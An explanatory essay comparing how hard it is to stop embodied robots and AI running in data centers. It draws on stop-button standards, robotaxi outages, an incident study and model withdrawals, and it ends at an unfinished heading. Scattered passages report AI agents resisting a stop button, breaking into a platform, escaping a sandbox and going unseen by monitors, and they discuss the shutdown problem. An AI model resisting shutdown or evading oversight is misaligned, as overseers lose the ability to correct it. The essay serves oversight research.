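# Are embodied robots easier or harder to stop than AI distributed across data centers?

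## What it means to stop an AI system, and the two arguments

Embodied robots, such as humanoids, robot dogs, drones and driverless cars, are machines that sense and act physically under the direction of artificial intelligence (AI) software. Data-center AI is software that runs as many copies on servers, usually in several data centers, and acts over networks by writing code, placing orders or sending messages. People may need to stop either kind quickly. It is not obvious which would be harder, since a robot has a battery that someone can pull out, and a data center has an address, an owner and an electricity supply.

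Public discussion tends to focus on the "kill switch", meaning any built-in way to halt a system on command. Having such a switch does not guarantee that anyone will use it, or that using it will be enough. For *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) had two language models sort about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. No stop occurred in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis.

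### What a robot consists of

The H2 Plus, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, shows the main parts. It stands 1.82 meters tall and weighs about 70 kilograms. Thirty-one motors move its joints, and a quick-release battery of just under one kilowatt-hour powers it for about three hours. Two Intel computers handle basic functions and users' software, while an Nvidia module runs the AI. The robot connects over Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, accepts software updates over the air, and has a remote emergency stop.

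Onboard computing means running a robot's AI on a computer inside the robot instead of over a network. Size limits how much of the AI can run onboard. According to a survey by the AEI Team, *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), openly available models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movement have roughly 1 billion to 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. One of them, OpenVLA, has about 7 billion. Another system in the survey uses a small predictor that runs in real time on the robot's own hardware. It has 7.4 million parameters, nearly a thousand times fewer than OpenVLA.

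Designers can run a robot's software entirely on the robot, entirely in the cloud, or split between the two. The choice depends largely on timing. Motor control works in milliseconds and choosing the next movement takes tens of milliseconds, while planning can take seconds. A round trip to the cloud averages about 100 milliseconds, and the connection sometimes lags badly or drops. Motor control and movement selection therefore have to stay on the robot, but planning can happen elsewhere.

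*FRoM-W1* (2026) split the computing for two Unitree humanoids in this way. Its large model ran on a separate workstation with two powerful graphics cards and sent its output over a wireless link. A computer inside each robot ran the control software that moved the joints. Battery life and speed both favor such a split. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) found that a nearby server with a high-end processor answered up to about three times faster than a robot's onboard computer, even counting the network delay. It also cites a finding that running the trained model on the robot itself can shorten the robot's operating time by up to about 45 percent. One server can also run the AI for several robots at once.

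Google DeepMind sells models for both arrangements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that plans a task and tracks its progress, and a second model that turns the plan into motor commands. A third, smaller model runs on the robot for places without a reliable network. Engineers can adapt the smaller model to a new two-armed body with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

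Many robots run part of their AI in data centers. If a robot's planner runs there, cutting the network connection takes away the planner but may leave the robot's balance and reflexes running. What the robot does next depends on how its makers prepared for the loss. A robot with all its AI on board can keep operating without a connection until its battery runs down. If many robots share one server, a fault or shutdown there affects them all at once.

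### What data-center AI consists of

The core of data-center AI is the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with this file and suitable hardware can run the model. Servers load the weights and run copies of the model, and each copy can work on different tasks for different users.

A model on its own only produces output. In Perez's example, a model asked to send an email produces a request, and no email is sent until a program with access to the account carries out that request. The program is ordinary software that holds the credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open accounts and services). Its owner can stop it by revoking a credential or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. So if a model resists a shutdown by writing that it objects, the text has no effect unless a program acts on it.

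The program and the model usually run on different firms' servers. Perez counts at least six places where someone could intervene: the model, the program's interfaces to outside tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. None of these interventions alone stops or undoes everything the system has started. If the provider stops the model from generating, instructions already issued may still take effect. If the user's company closes off one tool, the program may try another. Someone can restart the program on a different server. Cutting the power does not recall a payment already sent. Large online services also commonly have failover, the automatic transfer of work from failed servers to working ones, so that losing one machine does not interrupt the service.

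### Halting a system and keeping it stopped

A halt makes a running system stop acting, even briefly. A lasting stop is a halt after which the system cannot resume unless people allow it. The railway disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, which Perez recounts, shows how a halt can fail to become a lasting stop. On the evening of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above the town. The hand brakes alone were too few to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut down its engine, as railway instructions directed, and the air pressure slowly leaked away. Shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll, and it derailed in the center of town, where 47 people died. Regulators later wrote rules for securing stopped trains.

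A stop is lasting if people keep control over whether the system resumes, even if they later restart it. Anthropic kept that control when it withdrew two models in June 2026 and later restored them.

The third term is safe state, a condition in which a halted machine or service does no further harm. A two-legged robot stays upright because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power can drop 70 kilograms on anyone standing next to it. A driverless car that obeys a stop command on a railway crossing is still a danger. Stopping software can also cause harm, because a hospital or a payment network may depend on it. The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act never defines one. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that automation teams must define approved exit states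 for industrial robots, so that a robot responds correctly when it loses its authorization to act.

How much has to stop also matters. The smallest target is a single robot or a single running copy of a model. A fleet is many robots that share software, a maker or an operator, and a flaw in the shared software may require halting all of them. The largest target is every copy of a model, wherever it runs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a related distinction between stopping a component and stopping the process it takes part in. Switching off one instance ends the wider process only if the other parts depend on that instance or someone can interrupt them too.

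Legislators have faced this question of scope. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, defined a "full shutdown" as covering a model's training, the model itself and all derivatives that the developer controls, which left out copies held by others. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, also lists narrower steps, such as ending access or suspending one pattern of use. It would require developers to preserve the weights when a stop is ordered. This helps investigators, but whether the stop lasts then depends on who can access the weights.

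### Four paradigms of interruption

Perez sorts the ways of stopping dangerous technology into four paradigms.

- The escalator has a red button that anyone may press, because the danger is visible and stopping is generally safe. Even so, riders at a Massachusetts station in February 2026 passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the machine.
- A process plant, such as a refinery, needs trained operators who shut it down in a fixed sequence. An abrupt halt can cause the very release of heat, pressure or toxic gas that the operators want to prevent.
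- On a railway, halting one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do. Passengers, drivers and controllers each hold part of the knowledge and part of the authority.
- Agentic AI, which plans and carries out complex tasks with little human involvement, spreads its activity over models, tools and cloud services under different owners. A capable system may also anticipate the stop and act around it.

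Real cases can combine several of these paradigms, and robots do. A fixed robot arm with a red button beside it is close to the escalator. A humanoid that has to sit down before it loses power partly resembles the process plant, and a fleet of driverless cars on shared roads partly resembles the railway. Any of these robots moves toward the fourth paradigm once a sufficiently capable model directs it.

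### Faults, misuse and resistance

How hard it is to stop an AI system depends a great deal on why people need to stop it. The simplest case is a fault, such as a failed sensor or software that misjudges a situation, because the system doesn't resist the people trying to intervene. They still have to notice the problem in time, which Perez considers a serious difficulty with software agents that drift from their task in small steps that each look reasonable.

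Misuse by a person is different because the system may be working as its user wants. The user can hide the machine, restart it or buy another. Volkswagen's emissions fraud, another of Perez's examples, was this kind of misuse. Managers and engineers rigged the company's diesel cars to cheat on tests, and courts could punish those people.

In the remaining case, the system itself resists. A train resists stopping only through its momentum, whereas a capable AI agent might model its shutdown mechanism and act to defeat it. Philosophers and computer scientists call this the shutdown problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a natural objection to warnings about catastrophic AI, that people could simply shut down a misbehaving agent, and the usual reply, that doing so may be harder than it appears. Resistance is narrower than "rogue AI", which commonly means an AI system acting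 outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend, because a rogue system might still stop at once when someone finds the right switch.

### The two arguments

The case that robots are easier to stop rests on three premises:

- **R1.** Each robot is in one place.
- **R2.** People can disable it there.
- **R3.** Nobody can quickly replace the robots that people disable.

The opposing case, that data-center AI is easier to stop, also rests on three:

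- **D1.** Data-center AI runs at few sites, with known owners.
- **D2.** Owners or governments can cut it off.
- **D3.** It cannot continue without grid power, networks and human upkeep.

Under R1 and R2 together, someone can halt a robot by finding it and then pressing its button, removing its battery or damaging it. R3 would make the halt last across a fleet, because a new robot needs motors, a battery and a factory to put them together, while a new server can load a model from a file.

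Plans for governing AI put D1 and D2 into practical form. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, surveyed measures that governments could use for a coordinated halt, including tracking AI chips, gathering them in a small number of registered data centers, and fitting them with kill switches. They judged that monitoring or restricting AI at data centers faces no technological hurdles. They rated the same task for consumer computers at the lowest level of readiness, and warned that once powerful weights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very difficult. The argument from D1 and D2 therefore assumes that the weights have not spread beyond the known sites.

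D3 applies when an orderly shutdown has failed because the owners refuse to act or the system has locked them out of their controls. The servers still need electricity and people to repair them. If D3 is true, withdrawing those supports would end the activity, though it would also harm everyone else who depends on the same grid and networks.

Both arguments also assume that people recognize the danger in time, that they can trace it to components within reach, and that interrupting those components does not create a greater hazard. Sienicki and Sienicki identify these as the assumptions behind any simple shutdown. The first is more likely to hold for a robot swinging its arm at a bystander than for a slow fraud spread over thousands of accounts. For the robot, the third depends on what happens when its motors lose power.

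The two conclusions conflict only if "stop" means the same thing in both. Robots could be easier to halt while data-center AI is easier to keep halted, or the other way round. The answer may also differ between a single robot and a fleet of a hundred thousand. If a robot's planner runs on a remote server, the premises of both arguments apply to it.

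## Stop buttons and remote stops on robots

Premise R2 is that people can disable a robot where it stands. The premise is most likely to hold when nobody is attacking the robot and it does nothing to prevent a stop. Someone can then press a button on its body, or an operator can send a command from elsewhere. Either method usually stops a single robot quickly, but whether it ends up in a safe state depends on how it is built, where it is and, in a fleet, how many others stop with it.

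### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors at once.
- Category 1 brakes the machine under power, then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a standstill and leaves the power on, so that the motors can hold their position.

An emergency stop must belong to category 0 or category 1, so it always ends with the motors unpowered.

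Category 0 is the crudest of these and the most dependable, because it doesn't depend on the robot's software. A switch cuts the current, whatever the AI is computing. This suits an arm bolted to the floor. Its base cannot tip over, and its joints usually have brakes that clamp shut when they lose current, so the arm stops roughly where it was.

But a walking robot needs its motors to stay upright. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the robot safety company FORT Robotics, warns that a category 0 stop in mid-stride leaves the robot unable to catch itself or come down under control. The fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that made someone press the button.

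A category 1 stop can prevent a fall by letting the robot sit or kneel before cutting the power, but this takes a few seconds and requires working sensors and balance software. These often still work when other software fails. For example, if a humanoid's planner runs on a separate computer, the robot may still be able to kneel when the planner produces absurd instructions. If the balance software itself has failed, only category 0 remains, which works regardless of the software but drops the robot. Category 2 would keep the robot standing, but its motors would stay powered and the next faulty command could set them moving again.

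If a 70-kilogram robot is swinging its arms at people, they would probably accept that pressing the stop button makes it fall. But the button has to act directly on the power circuit. If it only sends a request to the robot's software, the software can keep the robot running, as happened with a robot dog whose AI resisted its stop button.

Bivans wants robots to use graded responses, such as slowing down, rerouting or pausing, and to keep the full emergency stop for the worst cases. His plan includes a constant wireless "heartbeat" between the robot and a site-wide controller, which would let the robot into an area or slow it down depending on how many people are there. His company has a commercial interest in such systems, and the article reports no trials. Graded responses would probably mean fewer falls, but they also add software that has to choose the right response and a wireless link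 that the robot has to be able to lose safely.

### An unfinished standard for robots that balance

Standards bodies are still working out what a self-balancing robot should do. In mid-2026, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was a committee draft at the start of its consultation. It covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to balance and could become unstable without power.

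The draft applies only in workplaces where public access is restricted or prohibited. It does not cover household, medical or military robots, road vehicles, or robots that a person steers continuously. A second part will deal with integrating the robots the draft covers into particular applications.

Novanta, a robot component supplier that is helping to draft the standard, describes the process in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around the middle of 2028. After the committee reviews the draft, it goes through a wider round of comments and voting across ISO, and then final approval. The drafters aim to define safety outcomes and leave the technical means to manufacturers, and they have no earlier standard for humanoids that balance to build on. Until they finish, manufacturers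 largely decide how a humanoid behaves when someone presses its stop button.

### Remote supervision in EU law

Only people within reach of a robot can press a button on it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, therefore requires autonomous mobile machines to have, where relevant, a "supervisory function" that sends information to a person at a distance and alerts that person to present or imminent danger. The supervisor can use it to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and into a safe state. The function may allow these actions only while the supervisor can see, directly or indirectly, the area where the machine moves and works. The machine must not be able to operate if the function is not active.

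Under that last rule, cutting off supervision is a way to stop the machine. The maker must therefore decide what a machine should do if supervision fails mid-task. The Regulation requires a safe state but does not define one for a two-legged robot.

The Regulation also requires that releasing an emergency stop button only permit a restart, not trigger one. The machine therefore stays stopped until someone restarts it, at least if it cannot tamper with its own controls.

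Cars fall under separate EU law, so these rules don't cover driverless taxis. A supervisor who has to see each machine's surroundings can oversee only a few machines, whereas robotaxi companies let the cars drive themselves and keep a limited remote staff to help when needed. Two large failures occurred when the connection or the staff could not handle the demand.

### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads in Wuhan, in central China, without pulling over. According to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so roughly a tenth of its local fleet stopped.

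Nobody is known to have ordered this halt. The police blamed a system fault, and The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) noted that almost four months later neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause. The available evidence suggests a problem with the connection between the cars and the company's servers. Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reported that an automated message in one car mentioned a "network issue". A Chinese commentary published a hundred days after the outage, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and that this triggered a "minimal risk" routine, which stopped each car on the spot. If this is right, the cars did what their designers intended, but stopping on the spot was a poor design choice.

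Passengers remained inside for up to about two hours. Police reported no injuries, but videos showed other vehicles hitting the stopped taxis from behind. A traffic officer said in a video cited by GDN Online that the doors opened, but some passengers were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic. Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* describes a passenger whose taxi stopped on an expressway. He needed more than a dozen calls over half an hour to reach customer service, and the staff told him to stay in the car. After an hour he called the police, who found someone to drive the taxi to a safe place. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another passenger repeatedly pressed the car's emergency help button, but the system hung up each time.

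The much longer stop that followed was deliberate. On April 1 Apollo Go's customer service confirmed that the company had suspended commercial rides throughout Wuhan. Later that month, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*, the authorities stopped issuing new licenses for autonomous vehicles, so operators across the country could not add robotaxis to their fleets, begin new pilot projects or expand into more cities. In early July most of the Wuhan taxis were still parked under covers in remote lots.

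Licensing resumed gradually that month, after an industry-wide review. Residents began posting videos of Apollo Go cars back on the road, some with safety drivers inside. By August 3, about four months after the outage, people in three Wuhan districts could order rides again. A technical failure had stopped a hundred cars for an evening, and people then kept the whole local service closed for months, with the cars parked out of the way.

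The Next Web calls the outage a "correlated failure", in which many vehicles fail in the same way at the same moment because they depend on the same servers. This dependence makes a fleet easy to stop, since an operator can halt a thousand cars remotely. A fault, or an intruder who gets into the same link, can also halt them. Remote stopping helps the case for R2 as long as the right people control the connection.

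China's regulators have since moved to reduce this dependence. A mandatory national standard, whose drafters completed the version for approval in June 2026, requires an automated driving system to respond reasonably by itself when communication is unstable or remote help fails, rather than leave the problem to remote staff. A car that met this rule could pull over by itself, which would have prevented much of the trouble in Wuhan. It might also keep driving for a while after someone deliberately cut its connection. Designers therefore have to choose how much a car may do without a connection, and robots that need no network are the extreme case.

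### San Francisco, December 2025

The Wuhan cars apparently lost contact with their servers. Three months earlier, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in San Francisco because too many of them requested help from remote staff at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city, including its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. Confirmation requests also spiked during the outage, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

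SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars, because a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the affected area. At least 63 times, someone had to retrieve a car by hand, and emergency workers moved at least two of these cars. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

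As the blackout continued that evening, Waymo carried out a second, very different halt. It suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Fortune reported that the pause lasted from Saturday evening until Sunday afternoon. So the company could still reach its cars and put them somewhere harmless, but it did so late. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist quoted by Fortune, called the episode a failure of operational management and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars got into difficulty. He also asked what would happen after an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

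An automated car that stops in a traffic lane may not have reached a safe state. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state such a car should reach when it cannot continue. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the term needs a lower limit that excludes pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not. A car that pauses there would then arguably belong to level 3 of driving automation, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the car must cope alone.

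Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. In this respect the fleet behaved like the trains in Perez's railway paradigm. Smith also points out that remote staff could not have helped any of the cars if the blackout had taken down the wireless networks too.

Waymo responded with a software update that gives the cars information about power outages so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. City officials were unhappy that their staff had to clear the streets. The head of San Francisco's emergency department told a hearing in March that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles" (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

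### California's freeway ban

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarizes the autonomous vehicle rules the state adopted in April 2026, which take effect in stages. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to manual controls. Local emergency officials can declare a zone off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave it. Officials want the cars to leave rather than stop because a car halted inside the zone may block a fire engine.

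The rules also let the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars may drive, and how many it may run. The DMV used that kind of power against Waymo in November 2026. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

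On November 11 the California DMV ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The company also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, which the order did not cover. It kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Service on city streets continued everywhere.

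This halt did the least harm of the three. It barred the cars from freeways but did not stop any in motion, so the harm was to passengers, who lost their freeway rides. The cars cannot return to freeways until regulators permit it. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) explains that Waymo must first show that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. By mid-November the DMV had given no date for their return.

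Waymo had itself halted freeway rides in May over the same problem with construction zones, but it resumed them later in the year, before the November incidents.

However, the ban came six days after the construction-zone incident, a delay too long to stop a car already heading for a road crew. It also relied on Waymo being willing to comply and still in control of its fleet. If Waymo had refused, or had lost control of its cars' software, the order would have had no direct effect on the cars, and police would have had to stop them one at a time.

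### Perez's study of 1,213 incidents

Halts on this scale make the news, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens when an AI system does harm. Perez's incident study covers a broader range of cases, drawn from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog that the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. The May 2026 edition held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez set aside 80 to develop his coding instructions, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each code the rest without seeing the other's answers.

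The models classified each incident by whether the AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. If a stop was possible but absent, they also classified whether technology or legal authority was missing. Where the models disagreed, Perez used rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole set. Excluding the 187 incidents in which the AI was not central to the harm left 1,213.

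Roughly 80 percent of the incidents involved no stop. In the 241 that did, institutions did most of the stopping. Companies withdrew products, agencies and courts issued orders, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access. Built-in cutoffs, or kill switches in the strict sense, accounted for only 32. The long stops in Wuhan and California fit this pattern.

The 80 percent figure includes cases where a system was withdrawn after the harm was complete, because the coding rules do not count that as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident is coded as having no stop. The figure therefore combines collisions that were over in a second with software that did damage for years, and it does not measure how often people tried to stop a machine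 and failed.

In 340 of the 972 incidents in which no stop was used, one was available. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, usually for lack of legal authority (506 incidents) rather than technology (126). Physical harms showed the reverse pattern, with technology missing in 51 of 64 incidents. This appears to weaken the claim that robots are easy to stop.

The details of the 51 incidents weaken that reading. Eighteen involved chatbots and similar systems, which caused physical harm through what they told people, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Only 15 involved vehicles and 9 involved robots. In the examples Perez describes, the missing technology was the ability to detect a hazard in time. The mall robot did not recognize the child as something to stop for, and in 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck trailer that its cameras could not distinguish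 from the bright sky. A better off switch would not have changed either outcome. These incidents raise doubts about whether anyone, human or machine, notices the danger soon enough to use R2.

Perez also found that systems acting with little supervision, such as driverless cars and patrolling robots, came to a stop in 32 percent of incidents, compared with 18 percent for simple tools. He cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of such machines or because the machines are more dangerous.

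Language models let one scholar, Perez, apply the same written questions to 1,400 incidents, and comparing two models' answers showed which judgments readers might dispute. The models agreed on what stopped the system in 80 percent of the retained incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 percent. Their agreement did not guarantee accuracy, since Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which both had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and changed the coding of five. He settled the disputes over physical harm himself.

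The finding about physical harms is among the less secure in the study, because there is no measure of agreement for the division into legal and technical gaps and Perez had not planned the breakdown by type of harm in advance. No coder, human or machine, can recover what the reports left out. The catalog contains incidents that became public, so it is unlikely to include a robot that a worker switched off before it hurt anyone.

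## Switching off AI that runs in many data centers

The operator of an AI service can stop its copies of a model remotely, much as a robotaxi company can halt its cars as long as it controls their connection. Premise D1 is that data-center AI runs at few sites with known owners, and D2 is that owners or governments can cut it off. Both premises are most likely to hold while every copy runs on servers that the model's owner controls or rents. Even then, having the operator stop the service works much better than switching off machines.

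### What happens when one server goes dark

Suppose a company runs 100 copies of a model, one per server, in three availability zones. An availability zone is one or more data centers in a cloud region, built to keep working when the region's others fail. Someone pulls the plug on one server. In a typical service, failover then works like this:

1. A load balancer, the software that distributes users' requests, sends every server a short test message every few seconds, called a health check. The dead server doesn't answer. After a few missed replies the load balancer stops sending requests there.
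2. New requests go to the remaining 99 copies. Users whose requests were in progress may see an error, or wait while their software tries again.
3. A control program compares the number of running copies with the number the operator has set. It counts 99 instead of 100 and starts a new copy on a spare machine. Once this copy has loaded the weights and answers health checks, it begins to receive requests.

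Traffic usually moves within seconds, though a large model may take minutes to load. Most users never learn that a server failed.

Cutting off a whole data center triggers the same steps on a larger scale. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, written for financial firms, describes how traffic may move to another region, backup systems may start up, and tasks already in the queue may still run. If the remaining data centers have too few free processors, the service slows down or turns some users away but keeps running. Stopping it by unplugging machines alone would require shutting down every site that runs the model or could start running it, and keeping all of them off.

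An operator can shut down its own service despite failover. The control program maintains the number of copies the operator has set, so if the operator sets that number to zero, it shuts the copies down and starts no replacements. The operator can also refuse all requests where they enter the service, or cancel the digital keys that customers' software uses. Either step cuts off customers, though the copies may stay loaded.

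D2 therefore depends on an operator who is willing to give the order and still controls the settings. An intruder or an AI system that had obtained the operator's credentials could raise the number of copies again.

### Six places to intervene

For each of his six sites of intervention, Perez sets out what a halt achieves and who usually controls it:

| Site | What a halt there does | How the activity can continue | Who usually controls it |
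|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Stops new output | Programs carry out instructions already issued | The model's provider |
| The program's interfaces to tools and services | Cuts the program off from a tool | The program retries, or uses another tool or route | The company using the agent |
| The server that runs the program | Stops the program | Someone starts the program on another server | That company, or its cloud provider |
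| The servers that run the model | Stops the model answering requests | The program keeps running, with its requests to tools under way | The model's provider |
| The processors | Withholds computing power | Export controls limit who can acquire chips, not what owners do with them | The chip maker or a regulator |
| The power supply | Stops the equipment | Effects on other systems remain, and the loss of power may damage the logs | The utility or the data center |

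The model's provider and the company using the agent can each shut off part of the system, and doing both is far more effective than doing either alone. If the provider halts every copy of the model, the agent's program can't choose its next step unless its owner connects it to another company's model. If the company using the agent cancels the program's credentials, the agent loses access to its accounts, but the model keeps serving everyone else.

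Software firms already sell tools that halt AI agents through their credentials. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, the "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account. MuleSoft says the halt order works even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios mentions no test of that claim.

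AI can also be interrupted in places other than the six sites. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 had communicated through a shared store of software components, so closing that store would have been another way to interrupt them.

Switching off AI at several sites requires several firms to act together, and Perez found no law that obliges them to. He compares the problem to the Conficker worm, which began spreading between computers in November 2008. Containing it took voluntary work by antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organizations that manage domain names. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

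Letting more people order a stop gives an attacker more people to impersonate. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez concludes that a separate mechanism should check who is giving the order, so that the agent neither judges the command nor controls the switch.

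Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, so Perez suggests that the law delay the final effect of certain actions, for example by holding a transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. Stopping the agent an hour late could then still prevent the loss.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Two days later, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

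According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down. The written order came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

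The order, an export-control directive, barred every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both versions. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) records that Amazon's cloud business, which also offered the models, posted a notice at 9:26 p.m. saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

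Fable, a model Anthropic described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", was switched off less than five hours after the written order. Nobody had to find or enter a data center. Failover did not keep it running, because the company that controlled the service was withdrawing it.

The case supports D2 but suggests a correction to D1. Customers could use Fable through Anthropic's own platform and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it ran at many sites, but only a few companies owned them. A request from Anthropic was enough to get Amazon to cut off its own customers.

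The stop lasted until the government allowed the models back. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved the return of Mythos for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable came back worldwide on July 1. During the stop, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic still had the weights and the means to run them throughout, so only the law kept the models off.

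The order cut off Americans only because Anthropic could not verify users' nationality. Otherwise, the company could have kept serving US citizens, and a dangerous model would have kept running for them. The order also depended on Anthropic's compliance. The company disputed the government's reasons but complied the same evening, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if a company refused.

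Withdrawing the model also did not remove the ability that had worried officials. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify them too. Stopping one company's model does little to prevent a misuse that many models can support. It is more effective when no other model has the ability, or when the model itself is the source of the danger.

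### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Before an operator can stop an AI system, someone has to decide that the situation calls for it. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in a test. Responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test.

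After the break-in, OpenAI changed its procedure. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Responders must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, whereas in June a responder who was unsure could let the test run.

OpenAI's own assessment, made with hindsight, is that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, reported that the company told members of Congress its longer-term aim is a shutdown that needs no human decision in severe cases. An automatic shutdown would save the half hour, but every false alarm would stop legitimate work.

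The half hour also starts only when there is an alert. In *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, Stan (2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, and ran for two and a half hours. An alert might also never come. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

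A company may also stop only some uses of a model. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's highest risk level for cyberattacks. According to Perez, OpenAI paused the internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

### Who may order a stop

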